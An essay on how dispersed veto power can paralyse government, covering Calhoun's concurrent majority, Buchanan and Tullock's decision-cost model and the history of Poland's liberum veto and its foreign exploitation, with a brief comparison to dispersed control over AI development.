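# How dispersed veto power paralyses government, from the liberum veto to AI

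## Why blocking power is dispersed, and how it can go wrong

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a single deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end its session by calling out "I do not allow". His objection blocked the bill under debate and voided everything the session had already passed. The nobles who held this right, known as the liberum veto, saw it as a safeguard of their liberty. By the end of the eighteenth century, the Commonwealth's neighbours had divided its territory among themselves, and people have argued ever since about how much the veto was to blame.

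A veto is the power to stop an official decision. Some vetoes are absolute, but a large enough vote can override others, as when two-thirds of both houses of the US Congress override the president. A veto player is any person or body whose agreement a change requires. The status quo is the policy that stays in force unless the veto players agree to change it. Under a threshold rule, k of a group's n members must agree before it can act. A simple majority in a body of nine means k = 5, and unanimity means k = n. Blocking a decision takes n − k + 1 refusals. If seven of nine members must agree, any three can block, and if all nine must agree, any one can.

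### The case for many vetoes

People who cannot hope to run a government may still want to stop it from hurting them. The word "veto" is Latin for "I forbid". In the Roman Republic, the tribunes of the plebs, the officers of the common citizens, could block the acts of magistrates and the decrees of the patrician-dominated Senate. This power did not let them govern Rome, but it made it hard for others to govern at the plebeians' expense.

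John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina politician with some forty years in American public life, built a general theory on the same idea in *A Disquisition on Government*, which he finished in 1849 and which appeared after his death. *Union and Liberty*, a collection of his political writings, reprints it. Calhoun assumes that people feel what affects them directly more strongly than what affects others, so whoever governs will tend to govern for his own benefit. In his view, elections make officials answer to the voters but do not solve this problem. Where the majority decides everything, the majority is the real ruler, and he sees no reason to expect more restraint from it than from a king.

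His main illustration is taxation. Even if everyone is taxed equally, the government pays the money out to only some people, such as officials, contractors and suppliers. The community splits into those who pay in more than they get back and those who get back more than they pay, and the second group gains from every increase in taxing and spending. If that group controls the government, elections will not protect the first.

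Calhoun did not think a written constitution would protect the minority. The majority would read the limits on its power loosely, the minority would read them strictly, and only the majority could enforce its reading. Dividing government into separate departments would also fail if the same majority controlled them all. So he proposed consulting each major interest in the community separately, through its own majority, and requiring the consent of every one. He called this the concurrent majority, to distinguish it from the numerical majority, which counts only individuals. He did not insist that every interest have a veto. Even if only a few great interests had one, he thought, so much of the community would have to agree that too few people would be left to plunder.

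Calhoun argued that a government in which each interest held a veto could still act, because the threat of paralysis would produce agreement. No interest could sacrifice another, and all would dread anarchy, so they would settle on measures that benefited everyone. His argument requires every veto holder to fear a stoppage more than it dislikes the available compromises. An interest has little reason to compromise if it can comfortably tolerate a stoppage, and no reason if it profits from one.

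Dispersing vetoes also requires deciding who gets one. Ross M. Lence, who edited *Union and Liberty*, asks who would decide which groups are significant enough, and how a minority inside a veto-holding state would fare against that state's own majority. The minority Calhoun wanted to protect was the South, as Infoplease's *Calhoun, John Caldwell* notes, and he defended slavery. Enslaved people had as strong an interest in the laws as anyone, but they had no institution through which to block them. A Southern veto over federal law would have protected slaveholders from the national majority and left the people they enslaved with no protection. This does not refute the general argument about majorities, but it shows that whom a veto protects depends heavily on who holds it.

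### How many consents to require

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat the problem as a matter of degree. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule before he knows which side of future votes he will be on. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they have him weigh two costs.

One cost of a decision rule is the harm a person expects from decisions that others make against his interest, which *The Calculus of Consent* calls external cost. It is greatest when any single member can decide for the whole group. It falls as the rule requires more people to agree, because fewer decisions will go against him, and it reaches zero at unanimity, because he will not agree to a decision that harms him.

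The other is the cost of reaching a decision, which rises as more people must consent, slowly at first. If a rule requires three consents out of nine and one person makes exorbitant demands, the others turn to somebody else. Near unanimity, they have nobody else to turn to. Each voter then has a monopoly on his own consent, which everyone needs, and can try to extract the whole gain from the agreement in return for it. A member who refuses a beneficial agreement for this reason is a hold-out. Buchanan and Tullock expect the rewards of such bargaining to go to the stubborn and the apparently unreasonable. They add that in a large group the cost might approach infinity, counting the good bargains that are never made.

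The person then picks the rule with the lowest total. The numbers below are invented and show both costs, in the same units, for a typical member of a council of nine.

| Consents required | Refusals that block | Harm from being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Sum | Sum if the harm is four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 7 | 60 | 4 | 64 | 244 |
| 5 | 5 | 34 | 12 | 46 | 148 |
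| 6 | 4 | 24 | 18 | **42** | 114 |
| 7 | 3 | 15 | 28 | 43 | 88 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 50 | 57 | **78** |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Here the member would choose six of nine. Buchanan and Tullock stress that simple majority has no special standing in the calculation. In the last column the decisions are more dangerous, perhaps because they can take away property or basic rights, and the best rule rises to eight of nine. This is the economic case for making some things harder to change than others. But if delay and failed bargains cost twice as much as in the table, the sum is lowest at five of nine (58, against 60 for six), and the member should want a less demanding rule.

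He should also compare each rule with leaving the matter alone. Suppose the problem costs him 50 if the council does nothing. With the original numbers, rules of five, six or seven consents are worth having. At eight or nine, the two costs add up to 57 and 120, which is more than the problem costs him, so he would rather put up with it.

Agreement becomes much harder to reach near unanimity less because of how many people must agree than because none of them can be replaced. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that getting all 51 members of a group of 51 to agree is much harder than getting any 51 out of 100, because a difficult member of the larger group knows that the others can find a substitute. Their practical example is a rule in some municipalities that lets 20 per cent of the nearby property owners block an exception to the zoning plan. The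 applicant needs the consent, or at least the silence, of 80 per cent. A stubborn owner who is offered compensation will hesitate to refuse it, since he cannot be sure that enough neighbours will join his protest. If every owner had to consent, he could hold out for everything.

The model assumes that people expect sometimes to win and sometimes to lose. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance where a society has permanent blocs and one of them is clearly dominant, which is more or less the situation that worried Calhoun. Both costs are highest in divided communities, whose members fear each other too much to accept a loose rule and differ too much to agree easily under a strict one. *The Costs of Decision-Making* advises such communities to do fewer things collectively, which is reasonable when the things they leave undone can safely wait.

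### Power to act and power to stop

In the *Disquisition*, Calhoun wrote that government rests on "the power of acting", and a constitution on "the power of preventing or arresting action". People who speak of "dispersing power" easily lose this distinction, though spreading one of these powers among many people has nearly the opposite result of spreading the other.

Buchanan and Tullock use street repairs to illustrate what happens when many people have the power to act, and the same example can show what happens when many people have the power to block. Suppose that any resident of a town may order repairs to his own street and that the town pays for them out of property taxes. Each resident gets most of the benefit of his order but bears only a small part of the bill, so the town ends up with far too many repairs. If every resident must approve each repair instead, nobody has to pay for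 a neighbour's vanity project, but a dangerous hole may stay open for years while one household bargains over the payment it wants for its consent. The town could avoid some of the waste under the first rule by letting one commissioner decide, and some of the paralysis under the second by requiring only most residents to approve.

The same difference applies to proposals to disperse control over AI. The power to act is dispersed if many companies can each build and release a powerful system. The power to block joint restrictions is dispersed too if none can take effect until every company agrees.

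A veto can protect its holder from a harmful decision and also block decisions that would benefit everyone. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock describe an oil field whose many owners drill into a common pool. Each owner's drilling imposes costs on the rest, so all of them could gain from a limit. An owner with unusually modern equipment may favour limits in general but object to the quota that a majority would set for him. A unanimity rule protects him from that quota, but it also lets any owner hold up every quota while everyone goes on drilling.

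If reaching agreement took no time or effort, this would not matter. The owners who gained most from a limit would compensate those who lost, and they would all sign. Buchanan and Tullock make this point, and they treat the effort of bargaining as the only good reason to depart from unanimity. In practice, bargaining can take more effort than the limit is worth, and the drilling continues.

### When standing still is the danger

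A veto over collective decisions protects its holder from what the group might do, but not from what individuals are already doing or from an outside threat that the group has not yet countered. How much protection it gives therefore depends on whether the status quo is safe, and for whom.

Defenders of unanimity can reply that a blocker imposes nothing on anyone, because he leaves things as they were. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, rejects this. He cites the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom for the view that government inaction is as much a policy choice as action. When some people want a change and others oppose it, one side must live with an outcome it did not accept, so no rule can give everyone a right of consent. In Rae's example, the principle entitles a man to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while another person's sick child goes unfed. The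 defenders' reply seems to fail wherever inaction harms people, though it keeps some force where a veto can at worst delay an improvement.

Rae also points out that Calhoun is ambiguous about whether a veto can undo existing laws. An ordinary veto only blocks new ones, which would have been little use to him because his state already objected to the federal tariff. Rae reads him as wanting each interest to be able to undo existing policy too, and the *Disquisition* does refer to consent to "keep" the government in action as well as to start it. Under that version, the fallback is no policy at all, which is a much more drastic risk than keeping the present law. Anyone assessing a veto needs to know which fallback applies.

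Gridlock occurs when veto players block action that the community needs. Even players acting in good faith may disagree so much that no alternative to the status quo suits all of them (political scientists call this an empty winset), or they may all want a change but fail to reach a deal. In an early case, the Roman tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed a land reform in 133 BC, and his fellow tribune Marcus Octavius vetoed it. The assembly removed Octavius from office on the grounds that a tribune must represent the plebeians' interests. Senators who hated the reform later murdered Gracchus, and a period of political violence followed.

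Capture happens when someone outside the body gains control of a veto through bribery, patronage or pressure. The table above shows why stricter voting rules make it easier for an outsider to block a measure, though harder to get one passed. Under simple majority rule, an outsider must win over five of the council's nine members to do either. Under unanimity, he needs all nine to pass a measure but only one to block it, and he can choose whichever member is easiest to win over.

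Alexander Hamilton saw this danger in the eighteenth century. In a passage of *Federalist* 22 that Rae quotes, he imagines the United States fighting a war alongside an ally and needing peace, while the ally wants to keep fighting. If making peace requires more than a simple majority, the ally can more easily use "bribes and intrigues" to prevent it. *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule* reproduces a passage in which even Calhoun, who admired the Polish constitution, granted that its extreme form of consent had let powerful neighbours control the election of Poland's kings.

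## How one deputy could end a Polish parliament

The liberum veto grew out of several older customs of the Sejm, most of which had worked tolerably for generations before anyone used them to break up a session. A new law needed the agreement of the king, the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies, and each sometimes refused. Dąbrowski (2003), in *Zasada jednomyślności w rozwoju polskiego parlamentaryzmu do roku 1652*, a study of unanimity in the early Sejm, notes that King Sigismund III blocked a law on vacant offices in 1618 and another on the mint in 1627, and that the Senate used its veto in 1631 and 1632. Many constitutions have three such veto players. The Commonwealth was unusual because every member of the Chamber of Deputies also came to hold a veto.

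### Instructions and equality

Each deputy came to the Sejm from a sejmik, a local assembly of nobles, and carried its written instructions. Perłakowski (2021), in *Between Liberty and Crisis*, distinguishes two kinds of mandate. A deputy with full power could accept what the king and Senate proposed. A deputy with limited power could accept it only on conditions his sejmik had set, so on paper he had to refuse if those conditions were not met.

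In practice the instructions were looser. Lewandowska-Malec (2025), in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto*, a critical review of a book on the veto, points out that most instructions required deputies to "try" to obtain something, so their sejmik judged them on their efforts, not the result. It held them to strict limits only on the level of taxes. Dąbrowski adds that the chamber could pass over a deputy who appealed to his instructions, and that deputies who broke theirs often pleaded the need for general agreement. These ways around the instructions did not always work. In 1625 four deputies stopped the business of the Sejm, and one of them declared that he represented several thousand fellow nobles and could do nothing against their will.

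A more dangerous kind of instruction forbade a deputy to take up any other business until the Sejm had met some demand. The nobles of the Kraków province gave their deputies such an order in December 1625, over the settlement of the province's tax receipts. In 1650 Stanisław Chrząstowski, a Calvinist, announced that he would not take up any business, in particular the country's defence, until the Sejm had dealt with the position of religious dissenters. Deputies like him were already using one grievance to hold up all other business, though the chamber did not yet accept that one deputy could do this alone.

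The ideal of noble equality made it hard to overrule dissenting deputies. All nobles counted as equals, whatever their wealth or education, and so did all deputies. If a majority could impose a law on the nobles of even one district, those nobles would no longer be equal to the rest. So the deputies argued until the opposition gave way, with the marshal, their speaker, mediating. According to Lewandowska-Malec, their ways of getting round a disagreement included leaving the matter to the next Sejm, seeking a compromise, and passing a law that bound only the districts whose deputies had accepted it.

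She holds that the Sejm never voted on laws. Dąbrowski does describe votes, but his clearest examples are elections of the marshal, after which the losers gave their votes to the winner so that the choice would count as unanimous. He also shows why majority voting would not have been a simple alternative. Mazovia had twenty votes if they were counted by deputy, ten if by sejmik and one if by province. Anyone proposing majority rule first had to settle whether to count deputies, sejmiks or provinces, and the districts that stood to lose would have had to agree.

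### The deadline and the package

The Henrician Articles, the terms that the nobles set for their elected kings from 1573, provided for a six-week Sejm every two years. Extending a session required general consent, which the Sejm needed regularly because persuasion was slow. Under John Casimir, who reigned in the mid-seventeenth century, some sessions lasted 70 or even 78 days.

Arguments about extending a session could become farcical. By Dąbrowski's account, the deputies from Volhynia grudgingly allowed two more days at the Sejm of 1638. A deputy named Jabłonowski then refused to allow even an hour, yet the session ran for another week. In 1642 the Kraków deputies walked out, and dignitaries caught them at the gate and led them back by the hand. A refusal to extend did succeed in 1637, when the deputies told their marshal, two hours before dawn, to take leave of the king, but that time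 most of the chamber wanted to stop.

The deadline mattered because drafts agreed earlier in the session became law only after final approval at a closing session, where both chambers met in the king's presence. A law of 1633 required deputies to begin this stage five days before the end, since they habitually left it to the last night. The Sejm also came to treat all the laws of one session as a single package, so if time ran out or an objection still stood at the close, every law failed.

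This gave a determined objector far more bargaining power than a veto over one bill. He could threaten to block measures he had no objection to but others badly wanted. In 1627 the Lithuanian deputies opposed closing the port of Königsberg, and the Kraków deputies replied that they would then agree to nothing else. Both sides backed down, the Lithuanians over the port and the Kraków deputies over the mint reform they had been demanding. In 1638 a group of Orthodox deputies under Adam Kisiel threatened to block the session, repeated their demands week after week, and eventually won the chamber's consent to their law. In both cases the threat worked as a bargaining tool because the deputies making it stayed in the chamber and wanted something.

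### From single laws to whole sessions

Early objections blocked particular measures. At the Sejm of 1611, for instance, objections defeated some resolutions and the others passed. Sejms did sometimes disperse with nothing done, but according to Dąbrowski, larger groups, never a single deputy, caused this before 1652. The chamber often ignored a lone protester, and in 1616 the general sejmik of Royal Prussia asked it to do so.

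The Sejm of 1652 was the turning point. Władysław Siciński, a Lithuanian deputy from Upita, cast his veto after the Sejm's six-week term had run out, not in mid-session as many people believe. In an account that the educational publisher GWO reprints, his contemporary Kazimierz Obuchowicz places the protest on the third day of an extension, when business was moving towards a good end.

According to an article in the Polish journal Teologia Polityczna, Siciński protested on 9 March against prolonging the session any further and left. At first nobody paid much attention. The deputies were still declaring their views on an extension when another deputy, Krzysztof Zelski, also protested and reminded them of Siciński's objection. The marshal, Andrzej Maksymilian Fredro, suspended the debate, hoping Siciński would return and withdraw his objection, but searchers could not find him. On 11 March,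 after almost two days of waiting, Fredro closed the session, and the Sejm dispersed without enacting any laws.

Deputies had refused extensions before, so Dąbrowski does not count this as a liberum veto in the full sense. What was new was that the marshal, Fredro, let one absent man's refusal stand. Lewandowska-Malec thinks he was right to take the objection seriously but should not have accepted it from a deputy who had left and did not come back. The other deputies could reason with an objector who stayed, offer him something or wear him down, but they could not negotiate with one who had gone. The danger was already familiar, because between 1637 and 1639 the Lublin sejmik had asked that protesting deputies not leave the hall.

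Over the next few Sejms the chamber still overrode an occasional lone veto, but acceptance of the veto grew. From 1666 the marshal had to suspend debate whenever a deputy objected. The chamber then sat idle until the objector relented, so a deputy willing to wait could use up the rest of the session. In 1669, at Kraków, the Kiev deputy Adam Olizar broke up a Sejm before its term had ended. Dąbrowski dates the first true liberum veto to that year. The veto had begun as a right to refuse extra time, but 36 years later, in 1688, it ended a Sejm before the chamber had elected its marshal.

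The University of Oxford's *When is a Parliament not a Parliament* calls the veto "the logical extension of the principle of unanimity". Lewandowska-Malec denies that the veto followed from unanimity, and she has good evidence, since the great majority of Sejms before 1652 ended successfully under the same requirement of general consent. The rule made the veto possible, but for a long time deputies also expected an objector to stay and argue, and felt free to ignore him if he was unreasonable. When those habits weakened, the rule itself provided no other way to restrain him.

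Several attempts to limit the veto failed. Reformers tried to distinguish protests in defence of the law from protests over private interests, to allow a veto only when the king, senators and deputies sat together, and to disregard protests lodged after the session had closed. Lewandowska-Malec thinks the veto had become too closely tied to freedom of speech for such limits to work. Few people wanted to give up unanimity altogether. Tazbir, in *Politics and Harmony*, reports that the historian Władysław Konopczyński found only eight writers before 1791 who called for doing so.

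### How often Sejms failed

Historians count about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, of which 53, or just over a third, passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of these failures, about one in five of all Sejms, to the liberum veto.

Some of the other 21 failed before 1652, when groups of deputies refused taxes or extra time. Later, a faction could also end a session by prolonging the debates. In 1740 the Potocki family and its allies exploited a quarrel over tax reductions until the Sejm broke up without accomplishing anything, and in 1746 the opposition dragged out the debates and the session ended in protests against continuing by candlelight. Perłakowski thinks that this power to obstruct and break up a session, which some historians call *liberum rumpo*, did more harm than the veto itself, because it kept the deputies from even reading and discussing bills. A protest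 could serve as a veto or as obstruction, so Jędruch's figure of 32 is best taken as approximate.

The share of Sejms broken also rose over time, which the overall average does not show. Kordel's *Królestwo anarchii* gives the share for each of three successive kings' reigns. The figure for the second reign can be checked directly against Kołodziej's *Proces legislacyjny na sejmach w czasach Jana III Sobieskiego (1674–1696)*, which counts twelve Sejms, half of which passed laws.

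| King | Reign | Share broken (Kordel) | Sejms that passed laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michał | 1669–1673 | 66% | no count given |
| Jan III Sobieski | 1674–1696 | 50% | 6 of 12 (Kołodziej) |
| Augustus II | 1697–1733 | 40% | 8 of 18 |
| Augustus III | 1734–1763 | no figure given | 1 of 14 (from Perłakowski's survey) |

Michał reigned for only four years, so his 66 per cent is based on only a few sessions. The two figures for Augustus II differ partly because a Sejm could fail without anyone breaking it. Ten of his eighteen Sejms, or 56 per cent, passed no laws, but he recalled the 1728 Sejm because he was gravely ill and died during the 1733 one. Leaving those two out of the failures gives eight of eighteen, or 44 per cent, which is near Kordel's figure. Some sessions are also hard to classify. The Sejm of 1712 passed a few laws and adjourned, then resumed and broke up in 1713 because the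 deputies would not agree to extend it.

Of the fourteen Sejms held under Augustus III between 1735 and 1762 that Perłakowski describes, only the one of 1736 passed laws. It met for two weeks at the end of a civil war over the throne, with Saxon and Russian armies in the country, and reconciled the king with the nobles who had fought for his rival.

The deputy who cast the veto seldom acted alone. Kordel stresses that the most powerful factions, rather than ordinary deputies, usually broke Sejms, to stop changes that would hurt them. Stanisław Poniatowski, who broke the Sejm of 1762, became king two years later. The factions' motives could be very narrow. Kazimierz Pac broke the Sejm of 1701–02 after the king passed him over for an office. In 1754 the Czartoryski family, until recently the leading reformers, ended a Sejm that might have annulled their share in the division of a great estate.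 Foreign courts also found the veto useful.

### Government without a working Sejm

When a Sejm was broken, existing laws stayed in force, which many nobles found perfectly acceptable. The trouble was with measures that needed fresh consent. Kordel points out that a Sejm broken in wartime could not vote taxes for the army, and one broken in peacetime could not pass reforms.

Much of everyday government fell to the sejmiks and to the magnates, the great landowning families. The sejmiks had never required unanimity quite as strictly as the Sejm did. They elected their deputies by majority, and at Proszowice in 1593 the first six of seventeen candidates took the six seats. But the veto eventually spread to the sejmiks too.

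At the centre, the king consulted councils of senators, which decided by majority vote. He chose when they met and what they discussed. Under Augustus II and Augustus III the councils dealt with the army, diplomacy, finance and the courts, and the sejmiks carried out their decisions. Perłakowski calls the councils probably the only central bodies that worked efficiently while the Sejm was paralysed. But he argues that the country still needed a Sejm in peacetime, because the councils could not reform the state and their decisions still required the Sejm's acceptance.

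The most powerful way round the veto was a confederation, a sworn league of nobles that decided by majority. Kordel compares it to a state of emergency, and the nobles used it only as a last resort. After Jan III died in 1696, the deputy Łukasz Horodyński broke up the Sejm that was to arrange the election of a new king, but the nobles revived it almost at once as a confederation. From 1702 to 1717 the Commonwealth operated under a confederation, which let the king and senators pursue their policies with much less hindrance. The Sejm that abolished the veto in 1791 was also confederated.

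But nobles could also form a confederation against the government. In 1703 the Sejm at Lublin voted taxes and a larger army after excluding some deputies from Greater Poland. That July the nobles of Greater Poland formed a confederation and rejected everything the Sejm had decided. The Commonwealth could make decisions by majority, but it had no settled rule about which majority counted, and the outcome sometimes depended on which side had more soldiers.

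### The Silent Sejm of 1717

The most successful way around the veto came out of a conflict of this kind. In 1715 nobles formed the Tarnogród Confederation to oppose the presence of King Augustus II's Saxon troops. Fighting continued for most of 1716 while the two sides negotiated for months. Grigory Dolgoruky, the envoy of Tsar Peter I, joined the talks for a time. The king and the confederates signed a treaty at Warsaw on 3 November 1716.

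Negotiators then drafted the laws in November and December, before the Sejm met, and every proposal needed the approval of both the king and the confederation's leaders. They signed the final drafts on 30 January 1717, and two days later the Sejm met in a ceremonial session to ratify the whole settlement. The usual procedure gave each deputy weeks in which to object. This time two parties, each with an army and good reason to want peace, settled the contents first and left almost no time for anyone else to reopen them. Including the drafting, the work took 129 days by a count that Perłakowski cites, about three times the length of an ordinary session.

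The silence is often blamed on the Russian diplomat Dolgoruky, but Perłakowski regards this as a myth. According to Jędruch's guide to Polish legislatures, Dolgoruky surrounded the building with 1,800 Russian soldiers and forbade anyone to speak, and Kordel repeats that he let no deputy take the floor. By Perłakowski's account, the confederates shut Dolgoruky out of their final sessions, and he lost all influence over the terms. When he reappeared on 31 December to plead for the hetmans (the army's commanders), the negotiators ignored him.

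The Sejm was not wholly silent either. Its marshal, Stanisław Ledóchowski, gave speeches welcoming the king and bidding him farewell, there was some discussion during the reading of the laws, and the participants even vetoed certain resolutions. Perłakowski's case is strongest on who wrote the settlement. Kordel thinks Russia imposed terms under which neither side would gain the upper hand, but the laws gave the king more power and control of the best part of the Polish army, which is an odd result if the aim was to keep him weak.

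The laws created a small permanent budget for the army and stopped the sejmiks from extending their own sessions at will. They also barred the hetmans from running their own foreign policy. Protestants and other religious dissenters among the nobility lost some of their equality. Nobles protested strongly at how the Sejm had passed the laws, but according to Perłakowski they never disputed the content. He considers the laws the most important reform of the Saxon period and the most the state could have achieved at the time.

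Some historians have argued that the fixed budget weakened later Sejms by removing their control over the army's funding. Perlakowski dismisses this, and the settlement clearly did strengthen the state. But the objection may still have some force, because Calhoun's defence of the veto depended on everyone fearing a stoppage, and a failed session became easier to tolerate once the army's income no longer depended on the next Sejm.

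The settlement also left the liberum veto in place for ordinary Sejms. The session of 1718 ended in an adjournment, which preserved the laws it had passed and the deputies' mandates. The session that opened in December 1719 broke up without passing any laws, after the Russian and Prussian envoys had won over the hetmans whose powers the Silent Sejm had cut.

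## How foreign courts used and protected the Polish veto

Foreign governments were paying for influence in the Sejm long before the Russian and Prussian envoys won over the hetmans in the winter of 1719–20. Teologia Polityczna names France and Brandenburg-Prussia as the first courts to see that the veto could serve their interests. The historian Urszula Kosińska, in *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej*, adds Austria and places the first attempts to use the veto in the second half of the seventeenth century. The envoys of that period mostly worked indirectly, bribing influential senators to pursue the paying court's aims at the Sejm or oppose plans that would harm that court. Breaking up a session was sometimes a way to achieve this, but was not yet the envoys' main aim.

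The Poles tried, with little effect, to limit the number of foreign diplomats at the Sejm or to send them away while it sat. A proposal at the Sejm of 1688–89 would have forbidden citizens to correspond with foreign monarchs, but the session broke up before it could pass, and the idea did not return until 1717. Nobles never approved of taking foreign money, though for a long time no law punished it.

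Russia began using the veto later, and at first it wanted Sejms to succeed. Peter I was fighting Sweden in the Great Northern War (1700–1721) and needed the Commonwealth's consent to several measures, so he had no use for a veto. He wanted the Sejms of 1701–02 and 1703 to make an alliance against Sweden possible, the assembly of 1710 to confirm Augustus II's return to the throne, and the Silent Sejm of 1717 to ratify the Warsaw treaty. His interest changed when Augustus began looking for other allies.

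### A veto nobody would cast

In 1718 Russian troops were still in the Commonwealth, although the war in Poland was over. Hoping to get them out, Augustus opened talks in Vienna with Austria and with George I, who ruled both Britain and Hanover. Peter ordered his ambassador, Grigory Dolgoruky, to break up that autumn's Sejm at Grodno by any means and to allow no change in the status quo. Dolgoruky spent heavily on bribing deputies.

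He also had natural allies in the hetmans. Kosińska (1999), in *Rosyjskie plany wywołania antykrólewskiej konfederacji i detronizacji Augusta II w 1719 r*, describes what they lost in the settlement of 1716–17. They lost their independent foreign policy and their control of the army's taxes, which had brought them enormous incomes. Command of the regiments organised on the Western model passed to Jakub Henryk Flemming, the king's Saxon minister, and so in effect to the king.

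Deputies connected with the grand hetman Adam Sieniawski complained at Grodno that he had given up this command against his will. Others answered that the hetmans were to blame for the Russian troops and drew pensions from the tsar. The opposition spent six weeks looking for someone to break up the session and found nobody. Its members were so afraid of prosecution before the Sejm's court that they avoided even meeting Dolgoruky. Under the veto, Dolgoruky needed only one deputy, and he had the money to pay one, but no deputy would take the risk while the king and most of the chamber were united.

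Perłakowski calls this Sejm the first that was almost certainly broken on a neighbour's orders, but he also writes that Dolgoruky was unable to break it and lists it among the successful Sejms. Kosińska counts it as a Russian failure, which fits the outcome better because the session adjourned with its laws intact.

### The hetmans' grievance

After this defeat Russia had to withdraw its troops and rely more on Polish partners. Kosińska estimates that it spent about 20,000 roubles, or 10,000 ducats, on bribes in a year when a Sejm met, in addition to the furs, precious stones and oriental goods its envoys gave as presents. The money paid for a standing network of agents and, when necessary, for a deputy to break up a session. The envoys also exploited the nobles' old distrust of the crown by spreading stories that the king was planning a war and wanted to make the throne hereditary and rule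 absolutely.

The hetmans were useful to Russia but not obedient. As soon as the king had left Grodno, Stanisław Denhoff, the field hetman of Lithuania, came to Dolgoruky by night on behalf of all four hetmans. He asked for the tsar's protection and offered to raise a confederation against the king. Peter was negotiating with Sweden, so he stalled. By February 1719 those talks were failing and he wanted the confederation urgently, but according to Kosińska the hetmans were now evading his ambassador's messages. The king of Sweden had died, and in January Austria, Hanover and Saxony had signed a treaty in Vienna aimed against Russia. Dolgoruky suspected that the news from Sweden had changed the hetmans' plans.

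Augustus needed the Sejm to bring the Commonwealth into the Vienna treaty. On 23 February 1720 the Russian ambassador Dolgoruky, the Prussian resident Friedrich Wilhelm Possadowski and the hetmans' party broke up the session in Warsaw. The deputies gave Flemming's command as their reason, but Kosińska (2004), in *Rosja wobec sejmu jesiennego 1720 r*, argues from Dolgoruky's correspondence that the main purpose was to keep the Commonwealth out of the treaty. Dolgoruky gave much of the credit to Stanisław Świdziński, a deputy for Rawa and a close adviser of Sieniawski. Świdziński had attacked the king over the command more than anyone else.

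The foreign courts did not particularly want the hetmans to get what they asked for, because a grievance that the king had settled could no longer be used to stop a Sejm. In the spring of 1720 a Polish envoy in St Petersburg reported that the king and the hetman Sieniawski had made up their quarrel. Peter was alarmed, and asked Dolgoruky whether deputies at the next Sejm could challenge the agreement on the grounds that it had been made without the Commonwealth's consent.

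### The Sejm that never began

The next Sejm opened on 30 September 1720. The opposition refused to elect a marshal until the king took the command away from Flemming, and without a marshal the chamber could not begin work. After some stormy days, the deputies routinely arrived at ten in the morning, sat for fifteen to thirty minutes and went home. On 5 November Krzysztof Zawisza, who had presided over an earlier Sejm and was chairing this one until the deputies elected a marshal, asked them one last time to do so. They shouted him down, stood in a circle for three hours in case the king gave way, and then asked him to close the session.

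No single deputy broke this Sejm, and Dolgoruky preferred it that way. He believed the court wanted the opposition to break the session openly, because that would give Augustus an excuse to bring in foreign troops under the Vienna treaty. If the Sejm never properly started, the British, Swedish and Austrian envoys could not put proposals to it, and the Polish ambassador to Russia could not report that Peter had refused to hand over Livonia, the Baltic province he had promised the Commonwealth in 1704. Dolgoruky also warned his Polish visitors that 100,000 Russian soldiers stood near the border and would treat the country as an enemy if other foreign troops entered it.

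Money seems to have mattered less than one would expect. Dolgoruky asked for funds repeatedly from April onwards, but Kosińska found no evidence that he received any that year, and he apparently made do with what was left from the previous Sejm. Prussia's first minister only promised that his king would not begrudge "even 200,000" (the currency is not given). On the other side, Dolgoruky reported that Britain and France had sent Augustus 60,000 écus, and that a Saxon official had gone to Leipzig to fetch 250,000 ducats. He had good reason to exaggerate his rivals' funds, since he was asking for more himself, and Kosińska cannot confirm what he says about the king's spending. At the local level, the court is said to have outbid Sieniawski's wife by only five ducats in the Warsaw district election to get its candidate into the Sejm.

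The Russian and Prussian courts hardly trusted each other. The Poles had intercepted Possadowski's letters, which exposed his Polish contacts, and Berlin had replaced him with Kurt Christoph von Schwerin. Schwerin urged a confederation against the king, which Dolgoruky thought would help Russia's enemies, and Schwerin was said to be warning Polish lords about the tsar's growing power. Peter told Dolgoruky to be pleasant to Schwerin and pretend to cooperate. This was enough because both courts wanted the Sejm to achieve nothing, and that goal did not require them to draft anything together.

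It is harder to say how far foreigners caused the failure. Zawisza wrote in his memoirs that the hetmans' command was the pretext and that Dolgoruky's policy did more. Kosińska points out that Tomasz Ciesielski's modern study of the hetmans' campaign overlooks the international side. But the hetmans had wanted their regiments back since 1717, and many deputies carried instructions to support them, so there would probably have been a fight without any ambassador. Much of the evidence for Dolgoruky's influence also comes from his own letters to his employer. The letters do show him encouraging the opposition to hold out, promising the hetmans that they would regain their powers once Russia had made peace with Sweden, and restraining them from a revolt that might have brought in other armies.

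### Why the Sejms of 1724 and 1726 survived

Perłakowski and Kosińska both blame Russia for the failure of the next Sejm, in 1722. Peter wanted to stop the Sejm of 1724 as well, by again exploiting the grievance over Flemming's command, along with a planned enlargement of the army and a dispute over Courland, a duchy under Polish overlordship. This time Augustus came to terms with the hetmans beforehand, Flemming gave up the regiments that year, and the session adjourned with its laws in force. Russia could presumably still have found a deputy to pay, but it had lost the patrons who could protect him and the grievance that had rallied others to him.

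The deputies who met at Grodno in 1726 had good reason to quarrel over Courland. Its nobles had just elected the king's illegitimate son, Maurice of Saxony, as their duke, and Alexander Menshikov, the favourite of the Russian empress, was interfering in the duchy. The Russian and Prussian envoys both tried to break up the session, but by Perłakowski's account they failed because they did not work together. The deputies reformed the highest courts and decided to send a commission to Courland. They also banned the adjournment of Sejms, which had saved the laws of 1718 and 1724. No later Sejm of Augustus II's reign passed any laws.

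An outside power that wanted to break a Sejm had to do more than pay a deputy for his vote. The deputy wanted the backing of a magnate or hetman, since breaking a Sejm could ruin an unprotected man. He also needed a complaint that other nobles took seriously, or the chamber would press him to give way. If two foreign courts were involved, they at least had to avoid getting in each other's way.

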